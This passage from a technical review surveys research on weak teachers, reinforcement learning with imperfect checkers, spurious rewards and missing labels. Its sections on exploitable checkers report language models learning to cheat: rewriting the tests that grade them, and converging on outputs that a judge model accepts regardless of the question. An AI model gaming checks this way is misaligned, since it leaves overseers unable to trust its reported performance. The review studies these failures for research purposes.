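Whether an experiment tests Yudkowsky's argument depends on which label is most common among cases that look alike to the student network, and on whether the student can represent the errors in the labels. If the right label is still the most common, a student that learns the labels well will learn the truth. If the student cannot represent the errors, it cannot copy them.

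| Source of the wrong labels | Was the right label the most common among similar cases? | Could the student represent the errors? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with errors biased towards one class | Yes, until the two labels tied | No | High accuracy until close to the tie |
| Random flips | Yes | No | Student much better than its labels |
| A smaller GPT-4-family model | Probably not for every kind of case | In part | PGR from near zero to above 50% |
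| Flips on the longest prompts | Not for long prompts | Yes | Student learned the errors quickly |
| A teacher with some of the student's features | Not where the teacher erred consistently | Yes | Almost no improvement |
| Teacher's label stated in the prompt | Not where the teacher erred | Yes | PGR of 0.2% |

The digit experiment does not test the argument. Accuracy was near 90% when the right label was slightly more common than the most common wrong one, and it fell to about 50% when the two were equally common. The errors were also random in the sense used in this report, because a 1 mislabelled as a 7 looked no different from other 1s.

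Experiments with real weak teachers are more relevant, and people on both sides cite them. In the rough estimate above, 28 of the student's 34 points of error coincide with the teacher's. The student would have made some of those mistakes with true labels too, so the estimate doesn't establish that copying is already the main obstacle to better performance, as one defence of Yudkowsky's position claims. Critics of his position who cite the same experiments leave out that students copied almost everything when Burns and colleagues made the errors easy to represent.

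The experiments support Yudkowsky's claim for errors that are consistent and easy to represent, but they count against the stronger prediction that more capable students always copy more. It remains unclear how easily a large language model can represent the mistakes of human graders. Burns and colleagues expect this to be easier than representing a small model's mistakes, because training on human-written text makes language models good at predicting people. They therefore warn that their results may be too optimistic. Wei and colleagues found that human errors usually harm image classifiers more than synthetic errors do, which is consistent with that warning. None of these experiments trained another model to maximise the student's scores, which is the step that creates the danger in Yudkowsky's argument.

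### Teachers that label unfamiliar cases

In the main GPT-4 experiments, the teacher labelled cases from the same source as its own training data, but a human expert may have to label cases unlike any she has seen. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, tested this second situation by training a teacher on ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, and having it label ImageNet-C, a set of photographs corrupted in 19 ways.

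The student was more accurate than its teacher on ordinary photographs but less accurate on 11 of the 19 types of corrupted photograph. It did worse on these even though it was trained and tested on the same type of corruption, so only the teacher was working with unfamiliar images.

Jeon and colleagues also found that teachers trained from different random starts varied much more in accuracy on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones. They designed their method, RAVEN, to identify the better teachers without true labels. The student first trains on cases where all the teachers agree. Training then alternates between fitting the student to a weighted average of the teachers' predictions and adjusting the weights so that the average better matches the student's predictions.

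The most accurate teacher usually got the highest weight. Jeon and colleagues report improvements over the best alternative method of 55% for image classification, 57% for text classification and 33% for preferences between answers. The shifts included photographs from new hospitals and a move from Indian to American medical examinations. But RAVEN depends on the teachers making different mistakes. If they all mislabel the same kind of case, the student learns that error in the first stage, and changing the weights cannot remove it.

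### Learning which labels to trust

Another approach is to discard labels that are probably wrong. Burns and colleagues kept only the labels the teacher was most confident about, but this helped only when the teacher's labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, instead train a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activations whether the teacher's answer is right. They train this network on a dataset with true labels, use it to score the teacher's answers to unlabelled questions, and train the student on the highest-scoring answers.

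The next table gives accuracy, in per cent, for a 14-billion-parameter student and a 0.6-billion-parameter teacher, both from the Qwen3 family.

| | General knowledge | Chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 52.6 | 6.9 |
| Student before fine-tuning | 79.4 | 0.0 |
| Student trained on randomly chosen teacher labels | 86.0 | 38.1 |
| Student trained on trusted teacher labels | 87.1 | 44.1 |
| Student trained on the same number of true labels | 87.0 | 39.9 |

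The general-knowledge results show a weakness of PGR. Before training on any of the teacher's labels, the student was already far more accurate than the teacher and had a PGR of 78% by the formula above. Training on random labels from the teacher raised this to 97%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore use a measure that starts from the untrained student's accuracy instead of the teacher's. On this measure, the student recovered 87% of the possible gain with random labels and 101% with trusted ones. The two measures can give very different values for the same result, so they should not be compared across papers.

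On chess, the student did better with trusted labels than with true ones, mainly because of the puzzles the method selected. When the researchers kept those puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the official answers, the student scored 43.6%, still above the 39.9% from true labels on other puzzles. The selected puzzles were easier on average, but a random selection of equal difficulty did not help a student of this size. Some of the teacher's supposed mistakes were also good moves. The chess program Stockfish often rated them at least as highly as the official answer, so the "true" labels had errors or omissions.

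The method worked less well with another family of models, OLMo2, where the largest student solved 41.5% of the puzzles when trained on trusted labels and 54.5% when trained on true ones. The method also requires true labels for a similar task, which relaxes the original premise that only a weak teacher is available. A network trained on one set of multiple-choice questions worked on other multiple-choice questions, but its predictions got worse when the format changed, for example to chess. A developer who needs labels for a kind of case that nobody can check has nothing to train such a network on.

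The same experiments give indirect evidence about whether different models make the same mistakes. One comparison method kept only labels on which two separate teachers agreed. If the teachers made errors independently, they would seldom choose the same wrong answer, so agreement would be a good sign that a label was right. Compared with random selection, this filter raised the largest OLMo2 student's score on general knowledge from 74.7% to 76.7% but lowered the largest Qwen3 student's from 86.0% to 85.1%. The teachers may have shared many of their errors, or they may have agreed mostly on easy questions from which a large student could learn little. The agreement curves from 2023, which are more direct evidence, show that models of similar size make very similar mistakes and that the overlap shrinks as the difference in size grows.

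### Scoring without true labels

PGR requires true labels for the test and for training the model that sets the ceiling. People training a model on questions they could not answer would not have those labels. They could score the student only against their own labels, which would give it credit for copying their mistakes.

Random errors in the test labels would be much less harmful. With two classes, errors that are independent of the models' mistakes shrink the numerator and denominator of PGR by the same factor, so PGR does not change. Estimating it to the same precision does take more test cases. Systematic errors do not cancel, because they can favour the student, the teacher or the ceiling.

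A developer can therefore measure PGR only on tasks where experts can still produce reference labels, and has to assume that harder tasks will behave similarly. Burns and colleagues give a reason to doubt this assumption. The pretraining data for their language models probably contained answers to similar questions, so a weak teacher may only have needed to indicate which task to perform. Knowledge that no person has written down might be harder to bring out. The AlexNet experiment partly addresses this concern, because DINO was pretrained without image labels and the DINO students trained on AlexNet's labels still recovered about half of the gap.

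## Reinforcement learning experiments with imperfect checkers

A language model can learn from a checker that misgrades many answers, as long as the mistakes are random. But if the model can learn to trigger a particular mistake, training can destroy nearly all of the model's accuracy. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 seemed to disagree about how much wrong rewards matter, but they involved different kinds of error, and many tested models on problems the models had probably seen before.

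### Training on pass-or-fail rewards

Many of these experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, often 16, and the checker gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. The algorithm then calculates an *advantage* for each answer:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of 16 answers pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each failing one −0.58. The algorithm raises the probability of the tokens (words or parts of words) in passing answers and lowers it for those in failing answers, in proportion to the advantage. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

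Most set-ups also limit how fast the model changes. *Clipping* removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a fixed percentage, typically 20%, in one update. Some set-ups penalise moving away from the starting model.

Suppose a share *p* of the answers to a question are right, and the checker makes random errors with a false-positive rate of *a* and a false-negative rate of *b*. The average reward is *a* + J*p*, by the formula for a positive proxy label. Subtracting it from the expected reward of each kind of answer gives:

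right answer: (1 − *b*) − (*a* + J*p*) = J(1 − *p*)

wrong answer: *a* − (*a* + J*p*) = −J*p*

With a perfect checker, these values would be 1 − *p* and −*p*. Random errors therefore multiply the signal by J, which leaves its direction unchanged as long as J is positive. If J is zero, the signal disappears, and if J is negative, the model learns to give wrong answers.

Dividing by the standard deviation weakens the signal further on hard questions. If a checker has a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%, J is 0.7. In a large group where 25% of the answers are right, the difference in advantage between right and wrong answers shrinks to 68% of its value with a perfect checker. Where only 2% are right, it shrinks to 31%, because about six in seven of the answers that pass are wrong, and these false passes account for most of the variation in rewards.

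Because the checker grades whatever the model has learned to write, its error rates can change during training even if the checker does not. Suppose a checker accepts every answer with a certain feature and grades all other answers correctly. The model solves 30% of questions when it tries, but answers with the feature are always wrong. The feature always earns a reward, so training makes it more common:

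| Answers with the feature | True accuracy | Pass rate | False-positive rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 31% | 1% | 0.99 |
| 50% | 15% | 65% | 59% | 0.41 |
| 90% | 3% | 93% | 93% | 0.07 |

The checker would look excellent in an audit before training. A developer who watched only the pass rate would then see steady progress, including on held-out questions graded by the same checker.

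### Experiments with random errors

Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies of checker errors in *Checking the Checkers*. They report an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, so that right answers failed and wrong ones passed. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. J was 0.2, so the model learned from a fifth of the usual signal. When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on half the questions, J was zero and the model learned nothing.

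J doesn't predict every outcome. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 30% of questions, although J was 0.4, at which theory predicts only slower learning. The kind of error also matters. In code-generation experiments by Rad and colleagues with a J of 0.3, a model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

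Other experiments found larger losses at lower error rates. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the rewards for up to 15% of whole groups of answers, their model stayed within 2 points of its clean score. Reversing 10% of individual rewards instead lowered its score by 3.0 to 4.7 points. El Mansouri and colleagues also reversed individual rewards, and their models lost between 0.2 and 30.7 points. They trained the models for a fixed number of rounds, without clipping and with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In a short test, restoring clipping recovered about 6 points.

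With the penalty, random checker errors can lower a model's accuracy in a way that longer training does not fix. Random errors multiply the reward signal by J but leave the penalty unchanged, so training behaves as if the checker were perfect and the penalty 1/J times as strong. Suppose a model starts out right 10% of the time and the penalty has a weight of 0.1, which is high. If we ignore the division by the standard deviation, the model that best balances reward against penalty is right more than 99.9% of the time with a perfect checker, but only 45% of the time when J is 0.2.

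### Errors that the model can exploit

Gupta and Joshi contrast these results with experiments by Egashira and colleagues, who built arithmetic tasks and controlled the checker's errors. With a correct checker, the model reached 85.6% accuracy. When the checker also accepted any answer with a certain feature, accuracy fell to 0.6%. With a different feature, accuracy stalled at 64.3%. When the checker rewarded a third feature only half the time, the model did not exploit it, presumably because solving the problem earned about as much reward.

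The damage depended on the extra reward the feature brought, multiplied by how often the model produced it before training. A developer therefore can't judge the danger from the checker's error rate alone. A rare error can ruin training if it adds a lot of reward and the model sometimes triggers it, while an error the model never triggers does no harm.

Models have also exploited weaknesses that nobody had planted in the checker. In one experiment with a language-model judge, 94% of the trained model's outputs converged on a form that the judge accepted whatever the question. In another, training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs that differed only in their random seed, so chance seems to affect whether a model finds an exploit.

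Training before reinforcement learning also affects whether models cheat. Khalifa and colleagues let models alter the test that graded them, and two of eight learned to cheat. They then trained six models on worked solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating, before reinforcement learning. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. Both were Qwen models, while Llama-3.1-8B cheated little or not at all.

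A better checker helps, but Egashira and colleagues had to use it often. When they used a fully reliable checker on every tenth step, training was delayed instead of plateauing. They had to use it on every second step to prevent a collapse, and even then the model kept producing the feature.

Some false positives do little harm. Zhang trained a model on short programming tasks whose unit tests accepted some wrong programs. The incomplete tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on held-out tasks by only 0.2. Over 800 steps, the model didn't learn to write more wrong programs that passed the tests. The tests' flaws differed from task to task, so there may have been no single way to exploit them.

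A model can also act as its own checker. In some experiments, the answer key is the model's most common answer to each question. In one study, only 37% of these keys were right at the start of training, yet 92% of the rewards were correct, because most answers were wrong and seldom matched a wrong key, so they were correctly marked wrong. This method can help on small datasets, but longer training makes the model's most common answers even more common, whether or not they are right. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the training reward kept rising.

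### Gains from random rewards

In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, improved when trained on random rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Right and wrong answers had the same chance of a reward, so J was zero and the model should have learned nothing.

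Shao and colleagues rewarded models for matching incorrect answers and still got a large improvement, but mostly in Qwen models. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and even Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent mathematics competition.

One explanation is that the model had seen the test problems before. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word on 54.6% of problems and gave the correct answer to 53.6%. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set of problems released after Qwen2.5, Qwen completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly. This is strong evidence that Qwen saw MATH-500 problems in training, since a model could not guess the exact wording of half of them.

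The prompt format partly explains why a model that had memorised the answers needed training to produce them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much lower on MATH-500 when the questions came in a chat template, a standard layout for conversations, than when they came as plain text. Wu and colleagues found that most of its apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought its score with the template up to its score without one before training.

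Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions to test the model on problems it could not have seen, and trained it on those with 5 or 10 steps. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, and the trained model did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original. Random rewards gave unstable results with little or no gain, and reversed rewards quickly destroyed performance. The experiment supports the leakage explanation but does not rule out others. Long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in ways besides being unseen, and the correct reward here was a score based on how close the answer was, because exact matches were rare.

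Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorised answers inside the model. They measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on incorrect rewards, its perplexity fell on the answers to MATH-500 problems but rose on the full text of problems and answers. In Llama and OLMo models, both rose. Yan and colleagues traced the retrieval of answers mainly to layers 18 to 20 of Qwen, and could raise or lower the model's score on leaked problems by adjusting neurons there. However, they counted a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would include problems where the model had only learned to present its answer properly.

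### Rival explanations

Leakage explains why correct answers were available to the model, but not how random rewards led the model to produce them. Shao and colleagues suggested that clipping was responsible. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before clipping takes effect. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02, which is impossible, so clipping never stops its rise. Random rewards push every token up as often as down, but clipping could favour tokens that are already likely. Shao and colleagues thought this amplified Qwen's habit of reasoning in computer code, while Wu and colleagues think it amplified memorised answers.

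Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that clipping is too weak to have this effect. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary updates are at least 17 times as large as the clipping effect. This calculation isn't decisive, because random updates tend to cancel out over many steps, while a small push in one direction accumulates. Their experiments are more convincing. Random rewards often still improved accuracy without clipping, and accuracy sometimes fell with it.

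Chen and colleagues suggest that a model benefits from random rewards if it is already strong on the task. Random rewards raised the scores of the larger Qwen reasoning model QwQ-32B and of a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, but did not help the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. These results show that the effect isn't specific to Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They don't rule out leakage, because Chen and colleagues say the Llama base model and DeepSeek-R1 had both seen MATH-500 problems.

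Their mathematical argument is that random rewards do less damage when most of a model's answers are right. In a group of 16 with *n* right answers, a correct checker gives those answers a combined reward of *n*(16 − *n*)/16 above the group average. This is 4 with 8 right answers and 1.75 with 14. Random rewards remove all of this on average, so the strong model loses less, but both models lose the entire signal that separates right answers from wrong ones. The argument can explain why training disturbs a strong model less, but not why the model would improve.

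Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains that neither leakage nor current accuracy fully explains. They used newly generated arithmetic problems and two saved versions of the model OLMo-2. One version came from the end of general pretraining, and the other from shortly afterwards, when the developers had switched to higher-quality, more task-focused data. Mao and colleagues trained both versions on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the earlier version had written the answers, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later version gained 4.5. When the later version had written them, the earlier version gained 2.9 points and the later one 13.7.

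In another experiment, they replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, random rewards raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction seems to bring out an ability the model already has, which random updates sometimes strengthen.

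The highest scores in this work should be interpreted cautiously because they are the best of 16 or 32 runs. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, but picking the best run by its accuracy on problems with known answers does use that information. In one of the experiments with shared answers, the best run of the later version rose from 13.5% to 80%, while the average gain was 4.5 points. Mao and colleagues call what further training can get out of a model its *reachability*. Measuring this is useful, but it does not show which updates produce the gain.

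Leakage probably explains much of Qwen's improvement on MATH-500, but it cannot explain OLMo's improvement on newly generated problems. Whatever the full explanation is, a higher score on MATH-500 is poor evidence that Qwen2.5-Math learned anything from its rewards.

### Wrong labels that were right

Another problem with the experiments on incorrect answer keys was that some of the answers were right. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined the labels that Shao and colleagues had used, which were answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that a checker had marked wrong. In a random sample of 20, 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers but the official key listed only one, and in other cases the checker failed to recognise an equivalent answer.

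Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, then used a rule-based checker and a GPT-5 judge to find labels that matched one. They improved the judge's instructions after inspecting its mistakes, then found no errors in a fresh sample of 100. They removed 16.4% of the supposedly wrong labels, which left 12,769 problems with wrong answer keys.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems. Its accuracy with the wrong labels was lower than with correct labels, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 points on AIME problems and 8.5 points on AMC problems, another competition set. Training on the wrong labels worked no better than rewarding the model only for putting its answer in the required box. When they used random integers as the answer key, the model did worse than before training.

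The model still scored higher on a single attempt after training on wrong labels than before training, probably because it had learned the answer format. But when allowed several attempts at each problem, it scored up to 6.1 points lower than the original model. Training on wrong labels had made its answers more uniform. The wrong labels came from the model's own mistakes, so it could easily reproduce them, and it earned an average reward 149% higher than with correct labels.

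The average drop in benchmark scores grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. Zhu and Kang tried five improved training algorithms with 50% wrong labels, and none did consistently better than ordinary GRPO.

These results overturn the claim that answer keys hardly matter, but they do not explain the gains from random rewards, which used no answer key. The 9-point loss is larger than the loss of under 5 points that Zhu and Kang attribute to Shao and colleagues. The removed labels may not account for the whole difference, because Zhu and Kang used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, ten times the rate that Chen and colleagues give for the original configuration.

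Zhu and Kang also studied human mistakes. They took 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset in which annotators translated questions into database queries. One researcher corrected each example and another checked the correction. They found that 372 of the annotations (62%) were wrong. They trained five models on the original annotations and on the corrected ones, and tested them on a version of BIRD's questions that others had corrected and Zhu and Kang had inspected.

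Training on the original annotations gave 5.7 to 12.1% lower accuracy, depending on the model. This is better evidence about ordinary datasets than the mathematics experiments provide, because the errors were real, the test labels were close to reference labels, and the models came from several families, including Llama, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS as well as Qwen. However, the experiment covers only one task and a small training set.

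### Correcting the rewards

If a developer knows the checker's error rates, she can adjust the rewards. Cai and colleagues propose two ways of doing this. Their *backward correction* applies the Rogan–Gladen formula to each answer:

corrected reward = (reward − *a*) / J

With a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.2, a passing answer gets a reward of 1.29 and a failing one gets −0.14. Like the corrected losses, these rewards equal the true reward on average but vary more when J is small.

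The *forward correction* avoids the division and needs only the false-negative rate. It weights passing answers by *b* and failing answers by *b* − 1, or 0.2 and −0.8 in this example. Both corrections have to skip GRPO's usual normalisation, which subtracts the group average and divides by the standard deviation. Normalising would completely undo the backward correction, because it gives the same result for any increasing linear function of the reward.

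When errors are random, the uncorrected update already points in the right direction on average. The two forward weights differ by 1, as the original rewards do, so the forward correction only adds a constant to every reward, which doesn't change the average direction of an update. The corrections can still help by changing the balance between reinforcing passing answers and discouraging failing ones, or between the reward and the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

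Cai and colleagues estimate the checker's false-negative rate during training by sending a random sample of rejected answers to a small judging model. Suppose the checker accepts 400 answers and rejects 600, and the judge overturns 10 of 60 sampled rejections. The checker has wrongly rejected about 100 right answers, so its false-negative rate is about 100/(400 + 100) = 0.2. This assumes the checker never accepts wrong answers and the judge is reliable.

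The next table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on six mathematics tests.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Judge alone | Rule-based checker with forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 43.1 |

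The correction added about 1 to 2 points. Using the small judge as the only checker gave worse results than the rule-based checker every time, and it left the Llama model less accurate than before training.

Zhu and Kang found no such benefit. They gave the forward correction the true error rates for their mathematics labels, and it did no better than ordinary GRPO. On the database queries, models trained with the correction were 5.1 to 16.3% less accurate than models trained on the corrected annotations.

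The correction fails because these errors depend on the question. If the answer key for a question is wrong, right answers fail and answers that match the key pass, so J is negative for that question even if it is positive on average. Both corrections always give a passing answer a higher value than a failing one. The developer therefore needs a better answer key, because both corrections will reward the wrong answer to that question whatever error rates she enters.

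The corrections can still work when error rates vary from case to case. Cai and colleagues also tested errors that depended on an answer's format. The false-positive rate was 20% for all formats, while the false-negative rate was 5% for some and 45% for others. Training without correction lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average from 20.3% to 17.6%. Training with the backward correction raised it to 31.2%, and with the forward correction to 31.9%. J was 0.75 for the formats with the lower false-negative rate and 0.35 for the others, so a right answer was always more likely to pass than a wrong one in the same format.

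### Reconciling "robust" with "destructive"

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error determines what happens to training, and that the error rate determines how much it costs. Their survey groups the results roughly as follows:

| Checker's errors | Examples | Usual effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Reversed rewards, with J above zero | Slower learning, and sometimes lower final accuracy |
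| Systematic, but hard to exploit | Wrong answer keys, incomplete unit tests | A gradual loss of accuracy, or little change |
| Exploitable | A feature that the checker accepts and the model can produce | True accuracy stalls or collapses while the reward rises |

The difference between random and repeated errors resolves most of the apparent contradictions. Lv, Plesner and their colleagues reversed rewards at random and called training robust. Zhu and Kang used a model's own mistakes as the answer key, which rewards the same wrong answer every time a question comes up, and called wrong labels destructive.

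The grouping is less useful for predicting how a new checker will affect training. Gupta and Joshi call an error exploitable if the model can trigger it often enough for training to reinforce it, and developers often find out only when training goes wrong. Egashira and colleagues' product of extra reward and initial frequency is a step towards prediction, but it comes from simple arithmetic tasks and requires the developer to already know about the error.

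Only seven of the studies in the survey tested a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. In one, Li and colleagues retrained a judge on weaknesses they had found, which prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. But a new search found inputs that made the retrained judges accept between 9% and 31% of wrong answers.

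The evidence also comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. Most used mathematics problems, few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, and several central results come from a single run or a single pairing of model and judge. Leakage casts doubt on any result for Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500 or AIME 2024. Llama models collapsed under random errors that Qwen tolerated, but they cheated less, so results from Qwen may understate or overstate the problems in other models. The studies' set-ups differ too much for Gupta and Joshi to compare effect sizes. They found no training experiments with imperfect checkers on long tasks in which a model uses software tools, although audits have found that models can exploit the checkers for such tasks.

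## Studies of cases that graders leave unlabelled

In the experiments described so far, every case had a label, even if it was wrong. If graders instead skip 30% of cases at random, a developer needs about 1.4 times as many cases for the same precision. If they mislabel 30% at random, J is 0.4 and she needs about six times as many. Random gaps therefore do much less harm than random errors, but graders tend to skip the hard cases, as the engineer did, and the labels on the rest give no direct information about the hard ones.

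Suppose a language model answers 1,000 questions and graders mark 700 of the answers without making a mistake. The model is right on 95% of the marked answers and 60% of the rest. Its reported accuracy is 95%, but its true accuracy is:

0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 60% = 84.5%

The developer sees marks for only 700 of the 1,000 answers, and 665 of those are right. The model could have got all or none of the other 300 right, so she can conclude only that its accuracy is between 66.5% and 96.5%. Marking more answers in the same way would not narrow this range, but if an expert marked a random 50 of the skipped answers, the developer could estimate accuracy on all 1,000 with a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

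### When it is safe to ignore a gap

Missing labels don't bias a model's measured accuracy if the reason they are missing has nothing to do with the cases. For example, graders might mark answers in random order and run out of time. The marked answers are then a random sample, so the model's accuracy on them is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy on all the answers. Statisticians call such labels *missing completely at random*.

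Whether a case gets a label can also depend on features that the developer has recorded, such as the length of a question. Suppose 690 of the questions are short and 310 are long, and the graders mark 630 answers to short questions but only 70 to long ones. The model gets every short question right and half of the long ones, so it scores 665 out of 700 on the marked answers, or 95%. If the graders picked the 70 long questions without regard to anything else that affects the model's accuracy, those 70 are representative of all 310. The developer can then weight the model's scores on short and long questions by each type's share of the full set, which gives 0.69 × 100% + 0.31 × 50% = 84.5%. Statisticians call these labels *missing at random*, which is confusing because they are missing at random only among cases with the same recorded features.

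This correction fails if the graders skip every long question, because the developer then has no scores for long questions to weight. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a single estimate only if labels are missing at random given the recorded features and every kind of case has some chance of being labelled. Otherwise, it derives only a range of possible values.

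When these conditions hold, a predictor that can treat short and long questions differently learns the same pattern from the marked answers as it would from all of them, though it has fewer long questions to learn from. Its unweighted test score would still be too high.

The most troublesome gaps occur when labels are missing because of the answer itself. Graders might skip the long questions they cannot solve, and the model probably gets many of those wrong too. If it were right on only 30% of the 240 skipped long questions, its true accuracy would be 79.7%, but the 700 marks would be the same, so no analysis of them could distinguish this case from the previous one. Lang and colleagues' theorem on unlabelled cases also has to assume that the skipped cases have enough labelled neighbours.

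### Bail decisions

Re-arrest records are the best-studied example of labels missing for reasons related to the outcome. They cover only defendants who were free before trial. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes how a judge decides whether to set bail and how much, and how a defendant who cannot raise the money may stay in jail. Which defendants lack a label therefore depends on their wealth as well as on judges' opinions of them.

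Judges may also use information that is not in the data, as *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) points out. Suppose judges detain the young defendants who behave aggressively in court and release the calm ones. The young defendants with known outcomes will mostly be low-risk, and a predictor trained on them will underestimate the risk of young defendants in general. A test on other released defendants would not reveal the problem.

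*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) and later work by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) recover some of the missing information by comparing judges. Both rely on courts assigning cases to judges almost at random and on some judges being more lenient than others, as *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains. The following numbers are invented to show how the comparison works.

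| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Released | 700 | 900 |
| Re-arrests | 105 | 171 |

Random assignment makes the two groups of defendants alike except for chance differences. The lenient judge's 200 extra releases therefore led to 66 extra re-arrests, a rate of 33%, compared with 15% among the people the strict judge released. The 33% rate estimates outcomes that the strict judge's decisions hid. It assumes that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would, and that judges affect re-arrest only through the decision to release. If one judge also attached stricter conditions to release, the comparison would mix the effect of those conditions with the risk of the extra people released.

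Nobody knows whether the 100 defendants whom even the lenient judge detained would have been re-arrested. So if all 1,000 defendants had been released, the number re-arrested could have been between 171 and 271.

Lakkaraju and colleagues use a method called *contraction* to compare a predictor with the strict judge. They would start with the 900 people the lenient judge released, whose outcomes are known, and remove the 200 with the highest predicted risk. This leaves 700, the number the strict judge released. If 84 of them were re-arrested, the predictor would have led to 21 fewer re-arrests than the strict judge's 105, with the same number of people detained.

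Contraction does not require outcomes for detained defendants, and it works even if the judges used unrecorded information. But it tests the predictor only on people the lenient judge released. If the predictor would have released some of the 100 people that judge detained, its mistakes on them would not be counted. The method also cannot assess a policy that releases more than 90% of defendants. Subject to these limits, the bail studies found that algorithms can outperform some judges at reducing reoffending.

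Some defendants have almost no chance of release under any judge, for example because the law makes them ineligible for bail. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga et al., 2018) proposes giving such cases a proxy label, the one that the experts' decisions imply. The developer labels defendants as high-risk if judges consistently detain defendants like them. But if the judges share a mistaken belief about a group, every proxy label for that group repeats the mistake, and no observed outcome can contradict it.

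A company could apply the judges' design to graders of AI output by randomly assigning answers to graders who differ in how readily they skip. Comparing the graders would let the company estimate the model's accuracy on answers that only some of them skip, but not on answers that all of them skip.

### Training on easy cases and testing on hard ones

To study cases that every grader would skip, researchers can take questions with known answers and withhold the labels of the hard ones during training. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, trained language models on easy questions and tested them on hard ones. They defined difficulty in seven ways, including expert ratings, the length of the question and the loss of smaller models. The main definition for each dataset was:

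| Dataset | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | Grades 3 to 5 | Grade 8 |
| MMLU (science, mathematics and computing) | High school | College |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no trivia) | 1 or 2 facts to combine | 4 or 5 facts |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 2 or 3 steps | 6 to 11 steps |

Their measure, the *supervision gap recovered*, uses the untrained model's accuracy as its baseline, as Uzunoğlu and colleagues' measure did. If a model gets 60% of the hard questions right without training, 68% after training on easy questions and 70% after training on hard ones, easy training recovers 80% of the gap. With Llama-2-70B and eight to ten example questions in the prompt, the figure was between 70% and 100% on all four datasets.

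Recovery fell when the gap in difficulty widened. On college science questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples 57%.

Training on easy questions can work better than training on hard ones, because people make more mistakes when labelling hard questions. Hase and colleagues cite estimates that experts are right on about 90% of MMLU questions but at most 72% of difficult graduate-level science questions. When they corrupted 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones, training on the easy labels gave higher accuracy on hard questions.

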